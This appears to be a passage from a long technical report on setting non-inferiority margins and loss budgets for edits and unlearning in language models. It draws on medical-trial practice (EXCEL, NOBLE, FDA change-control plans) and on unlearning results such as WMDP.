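- **Limiting the number of bad approvals.** A bad approval is one that is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. The policy sets a total error allowance of 0.2 for any window of 15 time steps, and the error risks of the tests in that window must not add up to more. Spread evenly over 15 proposals, this leaves each one a risk of about 1.3%. Once a test drops out of the window, its share becomes available again.
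- **Limiting bad approvals relative to progress.** This policy allows more errors if the software keeps improving. A version becomes a new benchmark if tests show that it is better than the previous benchmark, with no margin for losses. Expected bad approvals may be at most 0.2 × (1 + the expected number of new benchmarks), so four new benchmarks in a window would allow one expected bad approval. A second limit applies to false benchmarks.

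The second policy counts benchmarks instead of approvals because a company could otherwise increase its allowance by switching back and forth between two versions that are acceptable replacements for each other.

The next table shows the simulated sensitivity of the approved model. Specificity was nearly the same. In the first scenario, the company's proposals trade one endpoint against the other, as in the example above. In the second, its proposals improve for a while, then alternately worsen and improve. In the third, each proposal is four points better than the current model.

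| Policy | Gradual decline, final | Ups and downs, final | Steady gains, average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | – | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the first model | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Compare with the latest model | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Limit bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Limit bad approvals relative to progress | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

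Comparing with the latest model cost more than seven points of sensitivity in the first scenario, although the margin was five. Comparing with the first model cost about five points in the second. The two new policies did well in both. They were slower to approve real improvements, which shows in the last column, although all the policies that allowed updates ended that scenario at about 80%. (The paper's text mentions a final gap of 4% between two of them, which doesn't match its table.)

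The new policies failed when the models' relative quality kept changing. Some updates that were worse on average looked better for a while, and the policy that limits bad approvals accepted some of them. Average sensitivity was about 69%, compared with 71% for keeping the first model. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that comparisons between versions are stable before using either policy. They also suggest that experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years, because no automatic policy they studied could limit errors indefinitely without losing much of the benefit of updates.

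These are simulations of simple classifiers, with 50 runs per scenario, so the exact figures won't carry over to language models. Under the acceptability rule, an edit's target behaviour would naturally count as the endpoint that improves, so a series of edits with different targets would satisfy that half of the rule every time. Only the margins on everything else would then protect against losses.

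### What successive edits do to a language model

Researchers who edit facts have seen severe cumulative damage. In sequential editing, each edit starts from the result of the last:

M_t = E(M_{t−1}, S_t)

where M_t is the model after edit t, E the editing method and S_t the new fact or facts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, applied up to 1,000 such edits to Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B and tested general knowledge, common sense and mathematics along the way. Most methods did little harm in the first 20 edits. One, called KN, ruined the model in fewer than ten, while PMET left the scores almost unchanged after hundreds. When the team pushed ROME, MEMIT and PMET to 10,000 edits, the models answered every question with an empty string or random characters.

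Testing each edited model against the version before it could easily miss such a decline. A model that loses 20 points over 100 edits loses an average of 0.2 points per edit. Even if an edit flips only 2% of answers, a test needs about 31,000 items for an 80% chance of detecting a loss that small. The decline is also often uneven, so a developer who extrapolates from the first 20 edits may be badly wrong about the next 80.

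The risk of a rare collapse also adds up over many edits. If every edit carried the 0.4% risk that Caddeo and colleagues measured for single ROME edits, the chance of at least one collapse would be 33% over 100 edits and 98% over 1,000.

The models in these experiments are old, and newer methods do much better. AlphaEdit kept scores close to the original model's for 100 edits, and the method in *ManiEdit* did so for 500. The method in *EngramEdit* reached 5,000, but only on a model with a special kind of memory. On general tests, the best methods of 2026 have raised the number of edits a model can take from dozens to hundreds or thousands.

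Gentler editing methods have not stopped every kind of decline. Li and colleagues found that the older methods damaged different abilities at roughly the same rate, so almost any benchmark would have revealed the damage. In Anand's experiment, by contrast, the general exam score held steady over 1,000 gentler edits while the model got worse at telling good documents from misleading ones. A developer who tracks only the general exam through a long series of edits would miss that decline.

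### A budget for the total loss

A cumulative loss budget limits the total capability loss from all edits, measured against a fixed original model. The medical and editing papers don't describe one for language models, so the details that follow are a new application of their ideas.

In the series where every edit causes a one-point loss, each edit has an 80% chance of passing if the margin is two points, 12% of answers flip and each test has 7,400 items.

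| Edit | Total loss | Chance of passing against the previous version | Chance of passing against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 point | 80% | 80% |
| 2nd | 2 points | 80% | 5% |
| 3rd | 3 points | 80% | under 0.1% |
| 10th | 10 points | 80% | practically zero |

If an edit fails against the previous version, the developer can revise it and try again, so the decline continues after some delay. Testing each edit against the original model almost always stops the series at the second edit. It also blocks good edits, because once the model has lost two points, even an edit that does no further harm has only a 5% chance of passing. A developer who expects to make many edits may therefore want to allow a total loss somewhat larger than the margin for a single edit, but should justify that total by what users can accept, not by the number of edits planned.

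Dividing the budget equally among the edits is a bad idea. If ten edits share a total of two points, each gets 0.2 points, and showing that a harmless edit stays within that would take about 185,000 items at a flip rate of 12%. Testing the total loss directly takes far fewer items. Even if 30% of answers differ between the original and the tenth version, about 4,600 items give an 80% chance of showing that the total loss is under two points, provided the edits have done no harm overall.

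Adding up the upper bounds from ten separate tests would also exaggerate the loss. With 7,400 items and no measured loss, each test has an upper bound of about 0.66 points, so ten of them add up to about 6.6. A direct comparison of the first and last versions, with 30% of answers flipped between them, has an upper bound of about one point.

The developer should still compare each edit with the version before it, because this shows which edit caused a sudden drop. An edit should pass both tests. Using new questions from time to time also helps. If the developer keeps revising edits until they pass on the same questions, the model will gradually fit those questions while its other abilities decline.

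A developer who has used up the budget can go back to the saved original weights and apply only the edits that are still needed. For example, if three of ten edits correct the same fact, only the last of those three is needed. The rebuilt model needs its own full test, because applying several edits at once can also do damage.

### When the original is out of date

A fixed reference model protects against creep only as long as it is a sensible standard, and simulations by Feng and colleagues show one way it can cease to be. Suppose a model starts at 70%, further training raises it to 78%, and the budget still allows a score two points below the original. Later edits could then take the score down to 68%, ten points below what users are used to. The improved version should become an additional reference, and every later edit should stay within the margin of both.

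The opposite mistake is to replace the reference with a version that merely passed. If the model has dropped from 70% to 68.5% and the developer starts a new budget from there, the 1.5 points already lost are no longer counted. A good rule, taken from the requirement for a new benchmark, is that a version may become the reference only if tests show that it is better than the old one, not just non-inferior. Those tests should use new questions, because the best of many versions probably scored well partly by luck.

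Changes in the world can make an old reference misleading even if no better model exists. After an election, the original model answers questions about who is president incorrectly, while a correctly edited model answers them correctly. If such questions make up 3% of the test, the edited model gains three points on them, which can hide a three-point loss elsewhere. The developer should remove these questions from the test of capability loss because they measure the edit's purpose rather than its side effects.

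Users' needs also change. If most people now use the model to write code, a budget based on a test of general knowledge no longer protects what they care about. The developer can keep the reference model but needs a new test, and can run the old weights on it to find out how much coding ability earlier edits have already removed. Drug researchers can't go back and measure a new outcome in a 1990s trial, so their chains depend heavily on the constancy assumption.

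A new model trained from scratch can start a new budget, because its weights don't carry the damage from earlier edits. But users experience the change as one more update, and a new model can be worse than the old one at particular tasks. Before withdrawing the old model, the developer should therefore compare the new model with both the version users have now and the old model as it was before its edits. If the developer used only the current version, the losses from those edits would make the new model look better than it is.

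## Which abilities count, and by how much?

Even a budget for the total loss leaves open how to add up losses in different abilities. Suppose a developer tests ten abilities, or domains, and finds that one has lost 8 points while the other nine have lost nothing. The mean loss is 0.8 points, which meets a two-point margin. If the developer gives the damaged domain a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the loss becomes 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points and the edit fails. In general, the weighted loss is

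L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w₁₀L₁₀

where L₁ is the loss in the first domain, w₁ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. In this example the edit fails once the damaged domain's weight exceeds 0.25. More test questions can't settle the matter, because two developers could agree on every loss and still disagree about the weight.

### Virology and computer security

Some of the clearest evidence of concentrated losses comes from removing dangerous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers, along with an unlearning method called RMU. RMU retrains a few layers of the model. It pushes the activations in a random direction on text about the dangerous subjects and keeps them close to their original values on ordinary Wikipedia text.

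RMU worked as intended on Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion weights. It reduced accuracy on the dangerous biology questions from 75.3% to 30.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The next table shows the losses, in percentage points, on MMLU, the general exam with 57 subjects.

| Part of MMLU | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole exam | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| College biology | 4.9 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
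| Virology | 26.5 | 34.9 | 15.7 |
| College computer science | 1.0 | 6.0 | −3.0 |
| Computer security | 20.0 | 38.0 | 22.0 |

Yi-34B's virology score fell from 57.2% to 22.3%, which is no better than guessing. Its overall MMLU score fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%, because virology and computer security together supply 266 of the 14,042 questions. The drops in those two subjects lowered the overall score by about 0.7 points. The Center for AI Safety's project web page, *The WMDP Benchmark*, describes an earlier version of the method as leaving MMLU accuracy "nearly untouched".

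Some of the loss in virology may be hard to separate from the edit's purpose, but a similar loss occurred with a harmless subject. When the WMDP researchers made Zephyr-7B forget international and professional law, its score on jurisprudence, which it was supposed to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Its score on the whole exam fell by 4.1 points, and most of that drop was intended, since the two forgotten subjects make up about 12% of the questions. The overall score therefore counted the edit's success as damage and almost hid the unintended loss in jurisprudence.

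An average over all questions also weights each subject by its number of questions, although nobody chose those weights for this purpose. Professional law has 1,534 questions and computer security has 100, so a one-point loss in professional law counts about fifteen times as much as one in computer security.

Later papers still rely on such averages. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) uses the overall MMLU score as a "sanity check" on what the model has kept. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) scales accuracy on each subject from 0 (guessing) to 1 (the original accuracy), then subtracts the average for the forgotten subjects from the average for two retained ones. If forgetting is equal, a model that keeps all of one retained subject and 60% of the other scores the same as a model that keeps 80%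 of both. A method also scores higher if it pushes accuracy on a forgotten subject below guessing, which Wu and colleagues regard as a sign of damage.

### Where the damage falls

A developer who can't test every ability needs to know which to test first. In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew 100 sets of 50 passages for models to forget. After each unlearning run, they measured perplexity on the forgotten passages, on other passages about the same topic and on the other nine topics. In every combination of two models and three unlearning methods, the average damage was greatest on the forgotten passages and smallest on the other topics, though it never disappeared entirely.

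To compare the damage with the forgetting, they define a collateral damage ratio:

ρ = ln(perplexity after / before, on other text) / ln(perplexity after / before, on the forgotten text)

A value near 0 means that the edit was selective. A value near 1 means that it harmed the other text as much as its target, and a value above 1 means that it harmed the other text more. With ρ = 1.5, an edit that doubles perplexity on the target raises it 2.8-fold on the other text (2^1.5).

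Su and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and one method, gradient ascent. This method trains the model to get worse at predicting the text it is meant to forget. The last column applies their formula to the average rises in perplexity.

| Text | Rise in perplexity | Accuracy lost | Collateral damage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten passages | 4.97-fold | 9.3 points | – |
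| Same topic | 3.49-fold | 3.6 points | 0.78 |
| Other topics | 2.31-fold | 2.9 points | 0.52 |

The edit looks more selective when measured by accuracy than by perplexity, because the other topics lost about 31% as many accuracy points as the target topic. Gradient ascent is also the crudest of the three methods, and the other two raised perplexity far less.

The ratio can't serve as a margin because it measures how the damage is distributed, not how large it is. An edit that raises perplexity by 2% on the target and 3% elsewhere has a ratio of about 1.5, even though it has hardly changed the model. The ratio is more useful for comparing methods that forget equally well, or for finding the topics a particular edit puts at risk.

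Su and colleagues tried to predict the ratio before any unlearning. Their predictor relies mainly on comparisons between the two sets of text, and the strongest single clue was the distance between them in a standard numerical representation of meaning. It is unclear how well the predictor ranks the risks, because for one method on Llama, the rank correlation between predicted and actual damage is 0.59 in a table but at least 0.86 in the paper's text. But the finding that nearby topics are damaged most agrees with the WMDP results, so the first extra tests a developer writes should cover the topics closest to the edit.

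### The same method on a larger model

Test results from a small model may not show which abilities a larger one will lose. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (July 2026), Yin, Liu and colleagues studied a refinement that makes forgotten material harder to relearn. They applied it after each of 14 unlearning methods, on Llama models with roughly one, three and eight billion weights. The table shows by how many points the refinement lowered MMLU scores after five of those methods.

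| Unlearning method | 1 billion weights | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 3.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 20.0 | −0.4 | 1.5 |
| SAMNPO | 21.9 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| CRNPO | 19.3 | 5.2 | 10.2 |
| JensUn | 3.4 | 18.6 | 43.4 |

Yin and colleagues call the damage "strongly size-dependent". For most methods it shrank as the model grew, and eleven of the fourteen methods lost no more than about three points on the largest model. JensUn lost about three points on the smallest model, but on the largest its score fell to 23.5%, which is below random guessing, so a developer who had tested only the smallest model would have underestimated the damage. These are all losses in the overall score, and even a small one could include a much larger loss in one subject.

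### Stents, bypass surgery and a combined outcome

Medical researchers also combine different losses into one measure. The EXCEL trial compared stents, which hold an artery open, with bypass surgery for patients with a narrowed left main coronary artery, which supplies much of the heart. Its main outcome combined death, stroke and heart attack, so a patient who had any of the three counted as one bad outcome.

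*NOBLE and EXCEL* reports that the trial had 1,905 patients, and that after three years 15.4% of those with stents and 14.7% of those who had surgery had suffered at least one of these events. The rates imply an upper limit of about 3.9 percentage points for the difference, which is below the margin of 4.2, so stents passed.

After five years the rates were 22.0% and 19.2%. Healio's *EXCEL* (2019) called the results similar and described stents as an "acceptable revascularization modality". The difference of 2.8 points was not statistically significant, but *Beyond CABG vs. PCI*, a review of the two treatments, gives its 95% interval as −0.9 to 6.5. This result would have failed the three-year margin, although that margin didn't formally apply at five years. Deaths from any cause were 3.1 points more common with stents (0.2 to 6.1).

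Doctors still disagree about what this means, in part over how to define a heart attack around the time of the procedure. *Invasive Treatment of Left Main Coronary Artery Disease* explains that EXCEL's definition could count a rise in a blood marker alone, and that the results changed with the definition. The definition matters because surgery did worse at first, with 7.9% of surgical patients having one of the three events within 30 days, compared with 4.9% of patients with stents. Subtracting these figures from the five-year rates leaves roughly 17% for stents and 11% for surgery after the first month. In the combined outcome, the early advantage of stents, which depended partly on the definition, offset their later harm.

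A similar trial, NOBLE, counted repeat operations but not heart attacks caused by the procedure. Stents failed its non-inferiority test, as 28% of stent patients had a bad outcome, compared with 19% of surgery patients. The choice of which outcomes to count may have affected both trials' conclusions as much as the treatments did.

The other dispute is whether the extra deaths were due to chance. Death was one of several outcomes that the investigators examined, and the interval only just excludes zero. Later evidence makes a large difference less likely:

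- In NOBLE, 23% of patients with stents and 25% of surgical patients had died after ten years, according to CTSNet's *Percutaneous coronary intervention versus coronary artery bypass grafting for unprotected left main*.
- EMJ's *EuroPCR 2026* reports that a 2021 analysis of 4,394 patients from EXCEL, NOBLE and two other trials found no significant difference in deaths at five years.
- An analysis of the same four trials in May 2026 found none over ten years, according to Cardiovascular News' *Meta-analysis shows comparable rates of mortality at 10-years among left main revascularisation*, though EXCEL contributed only five years of data.

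PCRonline's 2026 commentary *NOBLE trial* still describes the evidence on deaths as conflicting. Missing data are a further problem. *On clinical trial fragility due to patients lost to follow up* points out that the two groups lost different shares of their patients to follow-up, and that one of EXCEL's analyses assumed none of the missing patients had had an event.

*Composite end points and competing risks analysis* uses EXCEL to argue that researchers must always examine each part of a combined outcome. The same advice applies to edited models, and so does the risk of false alarms. If an edit harms none of ten abilities and the developer tests each for a loss at the 5% significance level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant loss. The developer can check that result by writing new questions and testing the ability again, whereas cardiologists had to wait years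 for more deaths.

### Three rules

A developer can turn the results for separate domains into one decision in at least three ways:

- **Weighted sum.** The weighted loss must stay below a single margin. The sum of percentage losses that Lu and colleagues used for the Assistant Axis is the equal-weight version.
- **Domain floors.** Each ability has its own margin and must stay within it, as in the acceptability rule for medical software. Gains elsewhere can't compensate.
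- **Worst-domain limit.** The largest loss in any domain must stay below one margin. This is the same as giving every domain an equal floor.

The table applies them to four invented edits, treating the true losses as known. The weighted sum gives medicine, one of the model's ten domains, a weight of 0.3 and divides the rest equally among the other nine.

| Effect of the edit | Equal weights, margin of 2 | Medicine weighted 0.3, margin of 2 | Floors: 1 for medicine, 5 elsewhere | Worst domain, limit of 3 |
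|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine loses 8 points | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Poetry loses 4 points | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Every domain loses 2.5 points | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Medicine loses 4 points, the rest gain 2 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Weighted sums handle widespread losses well but let gains in one domain offset damage in another. *WeightBench* counts any gain as zero, which would prevent this if the developer applied the rule to each domain separately. Like *SAVeR²*, however, the rule would count chance losses but not chance gains.

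A worst-domain limit protects people whose needs the developer overlooked when choosing weights, if a test covers those needs. But it treats a lost point in poetry like a lost point in medicine, and it can allow a small loss in every domain. With domain floors, the developer can treat poetry and medicine differently but has to justify every floor. The edit with widespread loss in the table fails the medicine floor, but it would have passed if all ten floors had been 5 points.

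One compromise is the harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. Yin and colleagues use the harmonic mean of nine scores as their main measure of usefulness. If eight scores are 0.8 and one is 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.72 but the harmonic mean is only 0.45. This makes a collapse in one score easier to notice, but the harmonic mean is a poor basis for a margin because a drop of 0.05 in it has no obvious meaning for users.

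Every rule also depends on how abilities are divided into domains. Yi-34B lost 35 points in virology but only 5 in college biology, so a single "biology" domain would have obscured the virology loss. A developer who sees the results before choosing the domains could hide a damaged subject inside a larger one.

### Where weights could come from

None of these unlearning papers derives weights from what users need. Weights could be based on usage records, economic value or the severity of errors, but each of these would leave some people badly protected.

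Weights based on usage records are the easiest to defend, since an ability that accounts for 20% of requests gets a weight of 0.2. But if virology makes up one request in a thousand, a loss as large as Yi-34B's adds only 0.035 points to the total. Large losses can therefore go almost uncounted for people with rare needs, including specialists and speakers of small languages. Usage also depends partly on how well the model already performs, because people stop asking for things it does badly. If one edit damages an ability, its share of requests may fall, and further damage from the next edit would then count for less.

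Weighting abilities by economic value would protect programmers and companies that pay for large amounts of work. It would do little to protect schoolchildren, or someone who wants help with a benefits form, even if a wrong answer would cost that person a month's income.

Severity weights would protect people who ask about drug doses, but give less protection to the many who use the model for ordinary writing. They also require someone to decide how much worse one kind of mistake is than another, which is the same problem as deciding how many spoiled answers are as bad as one harmful one.

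A reasonable starting point is to multiply usage by severity, since a mistake matters more if it is both common and serious. If u is a domain's share of requests and s the cost of a typical mistake there, its weight is u × s divided by the total of u × s over all domains. Suppose medicine accounts for 5% of requests and a medical mistake is ten times as costly as any other. Its weight is

0.05 × 10 / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.34

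If the edit loses 8 points in medicine alone, as in the earlier example, the weighted loss is about 2.8 points and the edit fails the two-point margin. If a medical mistake is only three times as serious as other mistakes, the weight is 0.14, the loss is 1.1 points and the edit passes. The decision changes when a medical mistake is about six times as serious, and the developer could publish that factor like the earlier break-even rate.

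Even good weights can't fully protect a small group, because a weighted sum always allows a severe loss if few enough people suffer it. *The WMDP Benchmark* acknowledges that removing dangerous knowledge could harm defenders, especially in computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. The Center for AI Safety suggests giving approved users, such as security professionals and virology researchers, access to the unrestricted model. That could justify a lower floor for computer security and virology, but it wouldn't help students or small companies that never get approval.

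### The price of testing every ability

Requiring every domain to pass makes it harder for a harmless edit to pass. If each of ten tests gives it an 80% chance and each uses its own questions, the chance of passing all ten is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or about 11%. To restore an overall chance of 80%, each test needs a chance of 0.8^(1/10), or about 97.8%. In the earlier formula for the number of items, 0.84 then becomes 2.01, and the requirement grows by a factor of

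(1.645 + 2.01)² / (1.645 + 0.84)² ≈ 2.2

The developer doesn't also need a stricter error rate for each test. An edit that damages one domain by its full margin has at most a 5% chance of passing that domain's test, so its chance of passing all ten is also at most 5%.

The table assumes that the edit flips 12% of answers in every domain.

| Requirement | Items per domain | Total items | Chance that a harmless edit passes |
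|---|---|---|---|
| Average within 2 points | 186 | 1,860 | 80% |
| Every domain within 2 points | 1,855 | 18,550 | 11% |
| Every domain within 2 points | 4,000 | 40,000 | 80% |
| Every domain within 5 points | 640 | 6,400 | 80% |

Forty thousand good questions are hard to find, but five-point floors need only 6,400, which is also more than enough to test the average against a two-point margin. A developer can therefore set a strict limit on the average and looser floors on each ability, and tighten the floors only where mistakes are serious or the subject is close to the edit's target. A precise edit also needs fewer test items. If it flips only 1% of answers in a distant domain, about 330 items are enough for a two-point floor there.

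Looser floors still reject the most damaging edits. With 246 questions in every subject, the MMLU average, and the same 12% flip rate, floors of roughly 9.5 points would give a harmless edit about an 80% chance of passing all 57 subjects. Floors that wide don't protect against moderate damage, and subjects with only 100 questions need even wider ones. But virology and computer security each lost more than 15 points in all three WMDP models, so even ten-point floors would have rejected them all.

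## Who sets the margin, and when?

A ten-point limit on the loss in any subject gives no protection if the developer chose it after seeing that the worst subject had lost nine points. A margin limits damage only if an edit can fail to meet it, and a developer who already knows the upper bound on the loss can always set the margin slightly above it.

The earlier test with 1,000 items and a flip rate of 11% shows how much the timing matters. Suppose an edit's true loss is three points. If the developer declares a three-point margin in advance and accepts a 5% risk of error, the edit has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer would switch to a five-point margin after a failure, the edit passes whenever the measured loss is below about 3.3 points, which happens about 60% of the time. The loss would still be under five points, but if users could accept at most three, the test no longer protects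 them.

A developer could also secure a pass by choosing the error rate after seeing the results. The edit in the worked example passes a three-point margin at a 5% risk of error but not at 2.5%. Dropping a benchmark or changing the unit at that stage could also turn a fail into a pass.

### Margins taken from the results

Ternovtsii and Bilak judged their five model designs equivalent within a margin of 0.03 in average −log p, and also reported results for two other margins. The table shows how many of the ten pairs of designs passed at each margin. The last column covers the standard design that beat all five, and is calculated from their confidence interval.

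| Margin | Equivalent pairs | Standard design equivalent to the best of the five? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 of 10 | No |
| 0.03 | 10 of 10 | No |
| 0.05 | 10 of 10 | Yes |

With a margin of 0.03, the most different pair only just counted as equivalent, because its interval reached 0.030. At 0.02, half of the pairs would have counted as equivalent. The paper justifies the margin of 0.03 by comparing it with the gap between two training runs of the same design (0.013) and with the standard design's lead (0.033). Both figures come from the experiment, so nobody could have used them to set the margin beforehand.

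Their conclusion may still be right. When they trained the most different pair again on another collection of text, the gap shrank to about 0.001. This is better evidence than the original test because the new data played no part in justifying the margin. The choice of measure also mattered. On three tests of common sense and science, with a margin of two percentage points, only one of nine comparisons showed equivalence, but this result is hard to interpret because the models scored close to chance on some of the tests.

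Zhang and Yang (2026) handled the same problem more cautiously in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. They studied what happens when a newer version of a language model takes over scoring research proposals. In one experiment they gave the old and new versions the same facts about each proposal to see whether their scores would move closer together. The gap shrank by only 0.06 standard deviations, and the data ruled out an effect of 0.143 or more.

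Zhang and Yang call figures such as 0.143 "exclusion bounds" because they took them from the data and had not decided in advance what size of effect would matter. They therefore do not treat 0.143 as a margin or claim that the facts made no important difference. In a comparison of 33 proposals the bound was 0.427, which they consider too wide to support a finding of no effect. For an edit, the exclusion bound is the upper bound on the loss.

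They also had rules for deciding whether a new judge was fit for use, and acknowledge that they formalised the thresholds after seeing some of the results. They then froze the thresholds and applied them to two further pairs of models. A developer who thinks of a sensible margin too late can likewise freeze it and apply it to the next edit or to new questions.

### What trial reports disclose

Medical researchers have surveyed how often published trials explain their margins. *Clinical Equivalence and Non-Inferiority* (Mahon, Chambers and Taylor, 2020) summarises several of these surveys. It is a draft report for NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to pay for.

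The largest review, by Althunian in 2017, covered 273 articles on blinded drug trials from 1966 to 2015. More than half gave no reason for the margin. Only 17.2% of the trials based it on historical evidence of the older drug's effect, the method the FDA prefers. The share of that effect the new drug had to keep ranged from 0%, meaning it only had to beat a placebo, to 85%, with a median of 50%.

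Rehal's 2016 review of 168 trials found that standards of proof varied too. According to Mahon and colleagues, 27% of the trials used a one-sided 5% error rate instead of the usual 2.5%.

CONSORT is a checklist of what a medical trial report should contain. The 2012 version of its extension for non-inferiority and equivalence trials requires researchers to state and justify the margin. Many of the trials in Althunian's survey are older than this version, so the survey doesn't show how well that version works. Readers also need a dated trial plan to confirm that the researchers chose the margin before they saw the data, because a checklist for the final report can't prove this.

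In 2000, European regulators said that if a company hopes to show its drug is better but would settle for non-inferiority, it should put a margin in the trial plan. They regard widening the margin after the results as generally problematic, but they accept narrowing it. Accepting a narrower margin makes sense because data that rule out a loss of two points also rule out a loss of three.

### Do sponsors choose lenient margins?

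Companies that pay for trials have reason to prefer wide margins, which require fewer patients and make it easier for a slightly worse drug to pass. By the earlier formula for antibiotics, if both drugs cure 75% of patients, a ten-point margin requires about 590 patients in total and a five-point margin about 2,350. If hospitals can recruit 50 patients a month, the first trial takes about a year and the second almost four.

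The surveys don't establish that companies act on this incentive. When a trial report gives no reason for its margin, the margin may have been chosen for convenience, or the reporting may just be poor. A 2018 review by Aupiais of trials in children found that margins tended to be larger where samples were small, and suggested that the rarity of some diseases had influenced the margins. Researchers without a commercial interest face that pressure too. In the 175 comparisons that Soonawala and colleagues pooled, the new treatments did about as well as the old ones on average, which is hard to reconcile with widespread abuse.

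A stricter margin requires a larger trial, which exposes more patients to a treatment that may be worse and delays the answer for everyone else. Some treatments would never get a trial. If only 200 children with a rare infection can take part, the same formula gives a smallest workable margin of about 17 points. Insisting on 10 points would mean abandoning the trial or running one that would probably fail even if the drugs were equally good. Neither option helps a child who can't tolerate the existing drug, although a 17-point margin may be too wide to reassure anyone.

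The right margin also depends on who will use the result. NICE sometimes compares two treatments on price alone, which is fair only if they work equally well. Mahon and colleagues therefore doubt that NICE should accept a wider margin for a drug that is easier to take, though the FDA might. They argue that the tolerated loss should in principle be zero, but that in practice a committee would have to judge whether the margin was clinically insignificant. One committee member they interviewed wanted companies to disclose how they developed the margin, so that analysts and doctors could criticise it.

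The cost of testing is a weaker excuse for a wide margin when editing a model, but strict margins can still block useful edits. An edit with a true loss of 1.5 points should fail a one-point margin however many questions the developer uses, even if it would have prevented serious harm. A developer who wants a wider margin for that reason should make the case before the test. A margin fixed in advance can still be too wide, as it was in SPORTIF V.

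### Approving changes before they happen

When Feng and colleagues simulated updates to medical software, the FDA was still considering whether to approve such changes in advance. It now does. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company that sells an AI-enabled medical device can submit a plan with three parts:

- the changes it intends to make
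- the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them
- an assessment of their impact.

The agency reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises the plan, the company can make the listed changes without a new application each time. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that the company must follow the plan exactly. A change that can't meet the plan's "acceptance criteria" needs a new submission.

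This arrangement handles the timing well because the company has to commit to its criteria before it has results, and someone else can reject them. But the FDA's summary of the guidance, which refers to "continued safety and effectiveness", gives no figure for how much accuracy an update may lose, so each company apparently has to propose its own in its plan. The guidance is also non-binding.

To prevent margin creep, a plan for repeated updates should also name the version with which the company will compare each one.

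### The EU code limits gains, not losses

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. A company can do less testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, it doesn't need an independent outside evaluation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text.

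The reference model must have been on the market before the code appeared or have completed a full risk assessment. The new model must then meet three conditions for the risk in question:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause harm.
2. Its scores on relevant benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".
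3. The company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

In comparisons like this, the code treats each version of a model separately, so a company could compare an edited version with the original. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, calls the clause "pretty broad ranging". The speaker's example is a company that trains several sibling models at once, shows that one is safe and applies similar protections to another.

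The benchmark condition guards against dangerous new abilities, so it restricts only higher scores. An edit that wiped out a model's arithmetic would satisfy it. Severe damage might still matter under the third condition, because the code lists "lack of performance reliability" among the possible sources of risk. The code also encourages methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", but it doesn't define "unduly".

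It also doesn't define "negligible". The definition has to allow for chance, because if an edit changes nothing on average, the probability that none of ten independent benchmark scores rises is only about one in a thousand. There are two ways to allow for it. Suppose an edited model scores two points higher on 200 questions, with a flip rate of 12%. The standard error is about 2.4 points, so the rise could easily be luck, and a company might call it negligible. But the data are also consistent with a rise of six points, so a stricter evaluator would reject the model.

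The code leans towards the stricter reading, because it tells companies to allow for measurement errors with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". It also lets them disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially increase the risk. The code gives no numbers for either, so two companies could reach opposite decisions from the same scores.

### Declaring a margin for an edit

Neither these rules nor the editing papers above give a margin that an AI laboratory has published for edits to its own models, though one would be a useful precedent. A laboratory may still use a margin internally or have published one elsewhere. None of the 16 claims about compressed models that Singh audited had a margin declared in advance.

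The methods of trial planning and of Zhang and Yang suggest a procedure for edits, though neither the medical guidance nor their paper proposes it for this purpose. Before testing, the developer would write down:

- the reference model and the abilities to be tested
- the margin for each ability, its unit and the reason for it
- the questions, the marking rule and the exact version of any model that marks the answers
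- the error rate and the number of questions
- what will happen if the edit fails.

The marking model's version belongs on the list because an upgrade can change the scores greatly. When Zhang and Yang replaced one version of Mistral-Small with the next, the new one gave 93% of the proposals the same score. If a marking model like that scored both the reference model's answers and the edited model's, the measured loss would be close to zero and almost any edit would pass. Another upgrade, from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, raised scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. A developer who used the old version to mark the reference model and the new one to mark the edited model could hide a real loss.

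The developer can prove that the plan came first by publishing its hash, a short code, computed from the file, that changes if anyone alters the contents. Zhang and Yang locked their settings, prompts and analysis programs this way at each of six stages, and logged 17 later amendments. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, so the developer can keep the test questions out of future training data.

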